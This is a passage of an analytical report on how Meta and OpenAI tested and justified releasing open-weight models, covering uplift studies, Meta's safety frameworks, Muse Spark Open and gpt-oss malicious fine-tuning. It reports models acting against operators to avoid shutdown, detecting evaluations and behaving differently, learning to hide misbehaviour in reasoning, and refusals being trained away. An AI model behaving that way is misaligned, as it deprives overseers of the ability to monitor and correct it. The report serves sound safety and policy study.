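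That result is weaker than it sounds because, as Wan and colleagues acknowledged, the study could detect only large effects. By the standard formula for this type of test, the novices' 71 completed phases would give an 80% chance of a significant result only if Llama roughly doubled the rate at which they finished phases. If Llama had made novices 50% faster, the study would probably have missed it. These figures are a rough guide because the formula assumes that the phases are independent, but the 22% improvement was well below what the study could reliably detect.

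Everyone used Llama in the second hour, which made the results harder to interpret. Participants may have improved through practice, which would make Llama look more useful. They may also have been short of time, and at least one waited for long answers to finish because observers were watching, both of which would make Llama look less useful. Wan and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether the novices' improvement came from the model, chance or bias. They also noted that both computers were among the easiest on Hack The Box, and that Meta employees may not resemble real attackers.

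Meta's public wording was less cautious. In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" across all its tests of cyberattacks on third parties. That was accurate, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that there was no uplift.

### Other cyber tests, and a changing baseline

Wan and colleagues also ran automated tests. In one, a model tried to persuade another model, playing the victim, to open a malicious attachment or give up secrets. Four human graders scored a sample of these conversations from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. When Llama acted as an autonomous hacker against a Windows computer, it found open ports and some weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit them failed. On small, artificial programs with security flaws, the 405B model did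 best of all the models tested, beating GPT-4 Turbo by 22%.

Meta used a different baseline in each test of Llama's risks. For phishing, it compared Llama with rival models and concluded that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than what was already available. In the hacking study, the baseline was a search engine. For software flaws, where Llama was ahead of its rivals, Meta pointed out that AI still hadn't outperformed conventional tools and human experts on real programs. Each comparison is reasonable on its own, but Meta never explained why it switched baselines, and each one favoured release.

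The proposed safeguards mostly covered models on cloud companies' servers, not copies that attackers run themselves. Wan and colleagues recommended that these companies use Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta published with the model, to detect and block requests for help with attacks.

### The chemical and biological study

In the second uplift study, pairs of participants spent six hours writing a fictional plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some pairs had no formal scientific training, while others had some training and practical experience. The control pairs used only the internet, and the rest also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan for accuracy, detail, and the likelihood of avoiding detection and of succeeding.

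Meta found no significant uplift overall, or in separate analyses of the 70B and 405B models and of chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 was unlikely to increase the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

This study was better designed than the hacking study, because different teams worked with and without the model, and the tools made the test more realistic. But its result is much harder to check. Meta wrote that a preliminary study had confirmed that the sample was large enough, but it didn't report the number of teams, their scores or an estimate of the smallest effect the study could detect. Readers can't tell whether "no significant uplift" rules out a moderate improvement. Meta also didn't specify whether the teams used a version that refused dangerous requests. If they did, the study could have underestimated how much the model would help an attacker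 who removed the refusals.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, made this its main objection in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*. It argued that Meta had tested only the safest version, although researchers had removed the safeguards on Llama 2 for $200. The criticism was wrong about several cyber tests, including the hacking study, in which Meta used versions without the usual safety training or filters. It may have been right about the tests for chemical and biological weapons. Meta also reported no test in which it fine-tuned Llama to make it more dangerous, although Wan and colleagues themselves said fine-tuning could make an autonomous attacker more successful.

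In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that Meta's tests would have caught a dangerous capability but assumed there was none to catch. He expected the release to do more good than harm, and worried mainly about its effect on the development of future models.

### How the uplift evidence has aged

Other researchers reached similar conclusions at the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. RAND, a research organisation, had tested 45 people and OpenAI had tested 100, and neither found that chatbots gave a significant advantage over the internet. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full details. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but that the studies were immature. They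 also stressed that getting information is only an early step, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Several of them worked at Cohere and one at Mistral, both of which publish model weights.

These results come from models that are now more than two years old, so they don't show what a current model adds. The claim that AI couldn't outdo conventional tools at finding real software flaws is also out of date.

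Uplift studies have also changed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier studies for short sessions and, in some cases, groups of only 8 to 10 people, and adds that trials before release usually cover one model at a time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a large study and defines dangerous uplift. Its criteria include whether the weapons involved could cause at least 100 casualties and how often users succeed, since a single success could be luck. Meta published no comparable standard with its Llama 3 results.

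### The Frontier AI Framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta promised to publish its thresholds for intolerable risk. On 3 February 2025, it released version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, a safety policy covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons (Meta, 2025).

The process starts with six catastrophic outcomes listed by Meta. The three cyber outcomes are automated break-ins at well-protected companies, automated attacks on unknown flaws in popular software before anyone can patch them, and widespread financial damage from automated scams. The other three are the spread of known medium-impact chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to skilled groups, and the development of new biological weapons.

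Meta lists an outcome as a danger only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An outcome is net new if that type of attacker can't currently cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools. Meta therefore considers marginal risk when deciding which dangers to list, and leaves out any outcome that existing tools already make possible, however bad it is.

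For each catastrophic outcome, Meta writes one or more threat scenarios, which describe an essential part of the path to it. In the scam scenario, for example, a model runs a long fraud from start to finish, including gaining the victim's trust and moving the money, for far less than criminals would charge. Meta reasons that if a model can't get an attacker through an essential part of the path, it can't produce the catastrophe. Meta then identifies the capabilities that the scenario requires and tests the model for them, using a "reference class" of similar models to decide how closely to examine it. If the model has the required capabilities, Meta tests whether it could carry out the scenario.

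The results place the model at one of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Finding | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough | Stop development and limit access to a few experts |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but doesn't enable it | Withhold release and reduce the risk |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release, with safeguards that depend on the tests |

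Meta set no numerical threshold for "significant" uplift. It wrote that the science of evaluation wasn't yet advanced enough for one, so experts deliberate and senior leaders make the final assessment. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing, or requires further safeguards.

### Where were the benefits?

In section 3.3 of the framework, Meta commits to taking "both potential risks and benefits" into account for models below the critical threshold. It refers readers to section 4.4 for details, but the copy archived by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has no section 4.4. In section 4.3, Meta says benefits are hard to measure because they emerge slowly, the value of scientific research is hard to quantify, and people disagree about how much an economic gain matters to society. Meta considers it important to weigh benefits anyway, but doesn't say which benefits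 count, how much weight they get or who estimates them.

The thresholds also leave benefits little role in deciding whether to publish a model's weights, despite what Meta wrote about weighing them. Meta should consider the benefits of a model at the high threshold, because it is below critical, but the table of thresholds already rules out releasing it. A model at the moderate threshold can be released, so its benefits could change the decision only if Meta withheld it for not being useful enough. Benefits might still affect how Meta develops a model or which safeguards it adds.

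When Meta launched the framework, it returned to the national argument it had made to NTIA. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* called open-source AI essential to American leadership in innovation, economic growth and national security. A reviewer can't use that claim to compare the benefits of a particular release with its risks.

### What "uniquely enable" leaves out

The most disputed words in the framework were "uniquely enable". The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would meet the test if another model or a small group of human experts could also carry out the scenario. An appendix to the framework partly answers this. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as one without which the scenario would not occur, so its model would seem to fall outside the definition if a rival's published model could do the same job.

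The same appendix changes the baseline for uplift studies. The control groups in the Llama 3 studies had the internet, but under the framework a control group may use the internet, textbooks and "existing AI models". If a rival publishes a model that helps amateurs with part of a weapons scenario, and a year later Meta has one that helps equally well, Meta's model gives significant uplift over the internet alone but none over the internet plus the rival's model, so Meta can release it. If the rival's model makes a whole catastrophe achievable, that outcome is no longer net new, and Meta's rules allow the company to remove it from the list. Meta could argue that withholding its own model would prevent nothing in these cases, but that is true only if attackers can get the rival's model just as easily.

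The centre also objected that Meta's framework required a model to have "all" the necessary capabilities, so one that helped with a single important step might escape attention. This is partly right, since Meta's initial tests do look for the full set. But Meta's comparison with similar models can also prompt closer study, and a model can reach the high threshold without being able to carry out a whole scenario. The centre also objected that the framework covered only deliberate misuse, while AI agents were becoming more common, and that no US law required Meta to follow it.

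*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged the framework's cyber thresholds very high and its commitments very general. For example, the scenario for software flaws requires a model to find and exploit, cheaply or quickly, flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more on average. A model below that level could still do considerable damage. The vagueness matters more as governments come to rely on these documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, observe that new laws increasingly treat such frameworks as a way to hold developers accountable.

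Meta's framework addresses one earlier criticism by requiring testers to consider how an attacker could enhance a model, such as by giving it tools, and to account for how Meta plans to release it. This is closer to the testing an open-weight model needs than what Meta reported for Llama 3, but Meta still didn't commit to testing models after malicious fine-tuning.

### What Meta published for Llama 4

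Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, two months after the framework. The model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, describes the safety tests in general terms. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations". For cyberattacks, it identified the capabilities an attacker would need and tested Llama 4 and similar models for them, apparently following the framework. Meta doesn't report what it found in either area, how many people took part, or which threshold it assigned, so readers can only infer from the release that it judged the risk moderate.

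The same card gives the computing time and carbon emissions (1,999 tonnes) for training, along with pages of benchmark scores. Llama 3 had come with a long research paper, but the OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no equivalent for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* credited Meta with disclosing how it acquired its training data, which included public posts from Instagram and Facebook. Outsiders could examine the weights and run their own tests, but they couldn't check the tests on which Meta had based its decision to release the model.

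The licence also limited one of the benefits Zuckerberg had emphasised. It gave people and companies based in the European Union no right to use the multimodal models, though they could still use products that others built with the models.

Reviewers were harsher about Llama 4 than they had been about Llama 3.1. In *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, Mowshowitz put Meta among the labs that "cannot be relied upon to follow industry norms" and said people shouldn't trust such labs' claims about their models. Much of the anger was about performance rather than safety. But a developer that publishes only its conclusions relies on readers' trust, and Meta had lost some of that trust.

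In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that openness made the world safer. In July 2025, he wrote that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). In 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also covers loss of control, and kept its new Muse models closed.

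## Why did Meta keep its newest models closed in 2026 and open an older one?

With Llama, Meta published the weights of its best models, but it stopped doing so in 2026. In April it kept the first of its new Muse models closed. It published the weights of an improved version in October. By then it had a stronger model, whose weights it did not publish. Meta gave reasons at several points, but most were about openness in general rather than the model it was publishing.

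### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. It reasons in steps, handles text and images, and powers Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps. According to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*, Meta planned to let selected partners try the model through an API and might open later versions. In a post that month, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta promised to apply the same safety standards to open, API and closed models, but didn't explain why it had kept Muse Spark closed.

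On 10 August, Meta partly changed course. It published Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Meta made Glimmer by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume releasing "some" open models now that its Superintelligence Labs were up and running. He thus attributed the timing to the state of a new research group, not to risk, and his wording left unclear which models Meta would publish.

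Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. The release took just over nine weeks. In the meantime, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, which Wheatley's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) described as Meta's most powerful model yet. Constantin's *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026) reported on 12 October that Meta had also launched Muse Wonder, which the company said matched ChatGPT and Claude. Meta already had these two newer models when it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open.

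Muse Spark Open is still a large and capable model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and was built for coding and long autonomous tasks. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", whereas Glimmer came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had brought in to its Superintelligence Labs, said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). Meta may also have had other motives. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) points out that EU law rewards this kind of split with an exemption for open models.

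Holding a model back for a few months can be a sensible precaution, because the company can watch how people misuse the hosted version before it gives up control, and the marginal risk of release shrinks as competitors catch up. But Meta's October announcement doesn't report anything the company learned from hosting Muse Spark. A delay also protects a commercial lead, and Zuckerberg wrote in August that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 only after replacing it, which fits the commercial explanation, but the same thing would have happened if the extra safety work had taken nine weeks.

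### The argument of Zuckerberg's essay

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued that AI will be safe if many people have it. He did not believe a single superintelligence could be made good for everyone, because people want conflicting things and one system would have to favour some over others. He preferred a balance of power, in which people and institutions with their own AI systems keep each other in check.

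He illustrated this with lawyers and hackers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. If only one person had a superintelligent hacking system, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems.

The lawyer example is stronger than the hospital one, because each side in a lawsuit can answer the other. A hospital with a good hacking model is safe only if it finds and fixes its security flaws before somebody else exploits them. The comparison is weakest in biology, where Andrea Miotti's objection to the 2024 essay still applies.

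Zuckerberg addressed biological and chemical weapons separately, writing that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster, and said he would change Meta's strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. Waiting for harmful examples is a reasonable plan for a hosted model, which Meta could restrict the same day, but a poor one for published weights, because the people most likely to misuse the model could already have a copy by the time the first example appeared.

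Zuckerberg repeated his 2024 argument that defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and added that they will sometimes have better models too. Keeping the newest model closed while opening an older one could give defenders a better model, provided Meta let them use the newer one. This is probably the best safety argument for what Meta did, but he didn't offer it as a reason for the policy. He also proposed that leading labs give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it could secure critical systems before the models were released. Meta didn't say in October whether it had done this with Muse Spark 1.2.

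The part of Zuckerberg's essay that is hardest to reconcile with Muse Wonder is his description of the most dangerous scenario, in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Kitson contrasted similar remarks Zuckerberg had made on a podcast with Meta's decision to keep Wonder proprietary. The essay and the decision don't strictly contradict each other if Zuckerberg meant models that a lab never offers to anyone, since Meta had launched Wonder. But Meta can still alter, limit or withdraw a model it hosts, so users depend on the company and lack the independent power that the essay relies on for safety.

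### Which of the benefits need published weights?

Most of the benefits in the essay don't require open weights. Zuckerberg promised everyone a personal agent, a tutor, tools for invention, and free or affordable access to all of them. Meta can supply these through its apps, so they wouldn't count as reasons to publish weights under NTIA's rule, which considers only benefits that closed models can't provide.

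His case for open models in particular was shorter. He argued that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that America and its allies should lead an open ecosystem that will account for a large share of the world's AI use. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models, and asked Washington to loosen the rules on training data and to protect distillation. He didn't estimate how much any Meta release would contribute. Wang went further, according to Kitson. He expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and saw that as a good thing. In 2024, NTIA had counted such use partly as a risk.

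Meta was more specific in October. It described people running an advanced model at home on two linked Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. It had tested this setup by having the model change an iPhone app and edit video. Running a model this way does require its weights, but most households could not afford the equipment, although companies and universities could. Meta also claimed that open weights help safety research across the field, but gave no example.

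Much of the reaction to the essay concerned Meta's motives. Nolan suggested that the company wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) called Meta's AI strategy "struggling". In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, the software consultant Jeremy Daly called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". PPC Land, which covers the advertising trade, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's computers.

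These criticisms are reasons to doubt that Meta will stay committed to openness, but whether publishing Muse Spark 1.2 was a good idea depends on the model and on how Meta tested it.

### How the safety framework changed

Meta published version 2 of its safety framework in April, alongside Muse Spark. Version 2 kept the method of version 1.1, which starts from catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that lead to them, but changed the thresholds and much of the testing.

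| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk |
| Response | Stop development | Continue only with tested safeguards |
| High risk | The model gives significant uplift | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario |
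| Response | Withhold release and reduce the risk | Release once tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| "Net new" outcome | Attackers can't cause it with existing tools | Attackers can't cause it with existing tools, leaving out general-purpose AI |
| Risk areas | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who decides on release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

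Meta defines a model that "substantially contributes" to an outcome as a material factor in it, and one that "uniquely enables" it as the essential controlling factor. A model that does a third of the work in an attack could be a material factor without being essential, so a model can now reach the critical level more easily. However, version 1.1 required Meta to stop at that level, while version 2 lets it continue if its safeguards work. The practical difference is smaller at the high level, because under version 1.1 Meta was already expected to reduce the risk and then release.

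Under version 1.1, Meta could drop a catastrophe from its list once a rival's model made it achievable. Version 2 prevents this by judging whether an outcome is "net new" against what attackers could do without any general-purpose AI. The problem remains in uplift studies, though, because Meta still allows the control group to use existing AI models.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system, and can't regain the ability to. Meta tests for two ways this could begin: people lose the ability to evaluate a model before using it, or to monitor it in operation. Meta considers the risk about as likely for a closed model as for an open one. That is doubtful for monitoring, because Meta gives up this form of control when it publishes the weights, and whoever runs a copy then decides whether anyone monitors it.

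### New tests for open weights

Version 2 has much stricter requirements than version 1.1 for testing a model before Meta publishes its weights. If Meta is considering an open release, it must train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. When Meta checks safeguards, it must assume that an attacker can change the model's behaviour through more training. Meta's tests of Llama 3 and its promises in version 1.1 did not include this malicious fine-tuning.

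Meta also uses numerical thresholds, which it had said in 2025 the science wasn't ready for. For hacking, the tests begin with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single poorly defended computer, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and moves on to harder tests. Meta would confirm the high rating if, for example, the model got through a realistic company network without setting off an alarm or produced a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used software.

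Meta also has to publish a preparedness report with each major release, giving its test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. It promised to update the report promptly if it moved a model from closed access to open release.

### Does Meta still weigh benefits?

Version 1.1 committed Meta to considering both risks and benefits for models below the critical threshold. That sentence has since been removed from the section on thresholds, and Meta's list of changes doesn't mention the removal. The section still includes a note that final decisions "may also consider additional factors".

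The document still has a page on benefits later on. There Meta repeats that benefits are important to consider but hard to measure, and again gives no method. It says the purpose of considering them is to help it choose safeguards that reduce the risk without destroying the benefits. On that reading, benefits affect how Meta releases a model but not whether it does. Staff have to write down a model's expected benefits early in its development, but Meta doesn't promise to include them in a preparedness report.

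Meta comes closest to weighing gains against losses in its rules on hacking. If a model crosses the threshold, Meta will study whether it would help attackers or defenders more, considering their skill, money and motives, and may offer it to defenders first. This comparison covers only one kind of risk, and Meta doesn't say what result would stop a release. For biology, Meta sees benefits in giving trusted researchers a model with fewer restrictions, but through controlled access rather than published weights.

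So Meta still uses a threshold test. It can use Version 2 to judge whether a release is safe enough, but not whether the release is worth making or whether a hosted version would do nearly as much good with less risk.

### How dangerous was Muse Spark before safeguards?

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, covers the original model, not version 1.2. Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark would materially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it rated the model high risk before safeguards. It then added refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. With these in place, it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model in Meta AI.

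The deployed system refused or safely answered 98% of requests on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But on a general test of harmful requests, attackers who adapted their requests over a long conversation succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude and 37.6% for GPT-5.4. Detection and monitoring are meant partly to catch people who get past the refusals, and they work only while Meta runs the model.

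Meta also compared Muse Spark with three open models that it didn't name, on problems that tend to defeat people trying to make weapons.

| Test score | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

At least one public model was therefore about as capable as Muse Spark on two of these tests. Meta might have argued that opening Muse Spark would add little marginal risk, but it rated the model high, as it should under a rule that no longer excuses a model because similar ones exist.

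Meta rated Muse Spark's hacking risk moderate or lower, largely because its abilities fell well short of those needed to automate the threat scenarios in Meta's framework. It solved none of the longer attack scenarios in one test. It also trailed its rivals on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, solving 65.4% of the challenges compared with Claude's 93%. Meta also rated the risk of loss of control moderate or lower, but by a smaller margin. Muse Spark scored 47.7% on a test of whether a model acts against its operators, for example to avoid shutdown. The framework gives 50% as an example of the highest score Meta would accept from a sufficiently capable model. Claude and GPT-5.4 both scored zero.

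Muse Spark also seemed to detect when it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, observed this at a higher rate than it had in any other model. Meta found signs that this detection had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities.

### Did Muse Spark Open pass?

Meta said in its October announcement that the model met the thresholds for release under the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a different name from that of the April framework. Meta had given the model extra safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations", which it discussed in a separate post, *Developing capable models responsibly*. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said that a full evaluation report would be available soon.

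Anyone could therefore download the weights before Meta had published its full evidence. Meta had promised in April to update its report promptly after a change from closed to open access, which may allow a short delay. But a late report is less useful for open weights than for a hosted model, because Meta can't take the weights back if critics find a mistake in the report. The announcement doesn't give the model's risk level before safeguards or the results of any further training in dangerous subjects.

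The extra safety training is a weak basis for a release, because users can train it away. Meta made this easier, since PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced release-day support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Honest developers need these tools, but attackers can use them too. The model's size is some protection, because retraining 816 billion parameters takes expensive hardware, but once one well-equipped group has done it, others can download the result.

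Safety training still prevents misuse by casual users who download the model and never modify it, and it protects the customers of companies that host the model. Under Meta's rules, though, safety training could lower a model's risk rating from high to moderate only if it withstood an attacker's retraining, and the best methods Casper and colleagues reviewed didn't withstand it for long.

Even if Muse Spark 1.2 was as capable in biology as the original, it could have met the thresholds in a few ways. Meta may have found a method of training refusals that survives fine-tuning, which would be an important result for every developer of open-weight models. Meta had rated the original high because it couldn't rule out the danger, not because it had demonstrated it, so better tests may have shown that the rating was too cautious. Or the newer framework may set different thresholds from the one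 Meta published in April. Alternatively, version 1.2 may have had less knowledge of dangerous biology, for instance because Meta removed more of that material from its training data. Each explanation would need different evidence, and the announcement doesn't identify which one applies.

Muse Spark Open is also meant for work with outside tools, and anyone can connect it to any of them, which users of Meta AI couldn't do. In April, Meta reported that the original model complied with 26% of harmful requests on AgentHarm, a test of multi-step tasks, compared with 8.2% for Claude and 10.2% for GPT-5.4. Meta treated such results as a baseline for the future, because most of the attacks it had in mind required tools that Meta AI couldn't connect to. Meta may have reduced this compliance in version 1.2, but it can no longer rely on how the model is deployed to limit the harm.

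Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, also reported that a Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay came out. Under version 2, involvement in a major incident is a reason to update a model's preparedness report. Meta's October announcement doesn't mention the hack or whether Muse Spark 1.2 was involved.

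### What can the board decide?

Meta's April framework gave its board of directors only general oversight of compliance. In August, Zuckerberg wrote that it wasn't in his interest, Meta's or the world's for him alone to decide how Meta deploys superintelligence. Meta would therefore give its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He encouraged other companies to do the same and suggested an industry-wide version.

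This is an improvement on a system in which the same executives write the criteria and apply them. It also partly answers the senators who asked in 2023 who had decided to release LLaMA. But Zuckerberg didn't say whether the board reviews models before or after release, whether it can stop the release of one that fails, or whether it will publish its findings. The order matters most for open weights, because a review after release can't undo the release. He also acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, so directors who objected to a release would be opposing the person who controls the company.

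As he described it, the board checks releases against safety criteria. Nobody is responsible for weighing the benefits of publishing a model's weights against the risks. Muse Spark Open was the first large model Meta opened after announcing the new arrangement. When Meta announced the model, it didn't say whether the board had approved the criteria or reviewed the release.

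## How did OpenAI test gpt-oss, and did the tests justify the release?

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report was ready. OpenAI had done better a year earlier, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025 and published a paper about its testing the same day. The paper reported how capable the larger model became after OpenAI deliberately trained it to help with biological and cyber attacks.

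### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI had been wary of releasing weights since 2019, when it built GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version, with a little over 100 million parameters. It released two larger versions that year, watching for misuse, and published the full model in November. OpenAI couldn't take back a version once it was published, but it could decide not to release the next one. It saw no significant misuse, which suggests that it had overestimated the danger, though the delay did little harm.

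GPT-2 remained OpenAI's last open-weight language model for almost six years. The company did open other kinds of model in that time, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). In March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced that a new open-weight language model was coming. In July, OpenAI postponed it indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The delay lasted only weeks, but two strong Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing, which changed what it could claim about marginal risk.

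### The benefits OpenAI named

In its launch post, OpenAI said that the models would help emerging markets, under-resourced sectors, and small organisations that lack the money or flexibility to adopt closed models, and that companies and governments could run them on their own computers. OpenAI had worked with AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake on uses such as keeping data in-house and fine-tuning on specialised material. It hoped that the models would speed up safety research, and that American open models would expand "democratic AI rails". Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as wanting to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible".

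Some of these benefits are specific to gpt-oss and depend on its weights being available. The larger model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one on a device with 16, so a university or clinic could run them without a data centre. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had found that a model can learn to hide misbehaviour if its developer trains the reasoning to look acceptable, so it didn't train gpt-oss's reasoning this way. Researchers who want to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning can study gpt-oss and retrain it to see what changes.

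The main example in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is global health, where cost and privacy can rule out hosted models. On HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%. It nearly matched o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and did much better than the smaller o4-mini.

Other results in the model card make this example less convincing. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3%, but it scored 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba. Without web access, it answered 78% of a set of short factual questions wrongly, and gpt-oss-20b answered 91% wrongly. OpenAI's hosted o4-mini did little better, with 75% wrong, but a clinic that runs its own model to protect patients' data may also keep it offline, where it can't look anything up. OpenAI warned that neither gpt-oss model replaces a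 medical professional.

These benefits may still be large, but OpenAI didn't estimate any of them. A HealthBench score measures how well a model answers questions, not how many patients would be better off because their clinic could download gpt-oss instead of paying for o4-mini or downloading a Chinese model.

### How malicious fine-tuning works

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested gpt-oss by retraining it to be more dangerous, a method they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Developers had usually estimated the harm an open-weight model might do by reporting how often it refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues objected that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. OpenAI had told NTIA in 2024 that developers should test for such changes. The criticism is a little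 unfair to Meta, one of the paper's examples, which had run uplift studies for Llama 3, but Meta hadn't reported retraining Llama to make it more dangerous.

In malicious fine-tuning (MFT), the developer decides which attackers to plan for, gives itself at least their resources, trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible, and tests the result before release. If the developer can't bring the model to a dangerous level with its best methods, a less capable attacker probably can't either.

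OpenAI planned for attackers who had strong technical skills, a good training system, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. It made a version of gpt-oss-120b that complied with almost any request, then trained one copy further in biology and another in hacking. It used the training system behind its own reasoning models and didn't release the modified copies.

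The true upper limit may be higher than the MFT estimate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had limited training material, gave the model only simple tools, and didn't try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. In the model card, OpenAI described its hacking scores as probable lower bounds on the model's ability. The weights will also still be in circulation in later years, when attackers will have better methods and cheaper computing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method and noted that it left out better-resourced groups. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own work and then publish the result.

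OpenAI applied MFT to only two kinds of danger. It skipped a third that it tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because it thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in this area and unlikely to improve much with a little more training. For more ordinary crime and abuse, OpenAI tested only how well its own safety training worked. In difficult, realistic conversations about non-violent wrongdoing, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 69% of the time, compared with 66% for o4-mini. That figure is a poor guide to how a copy will behave after someone has trained away its refusals, and people are much more likely to use a cheap model for fraud than for making a biological weapon.

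### The biology results

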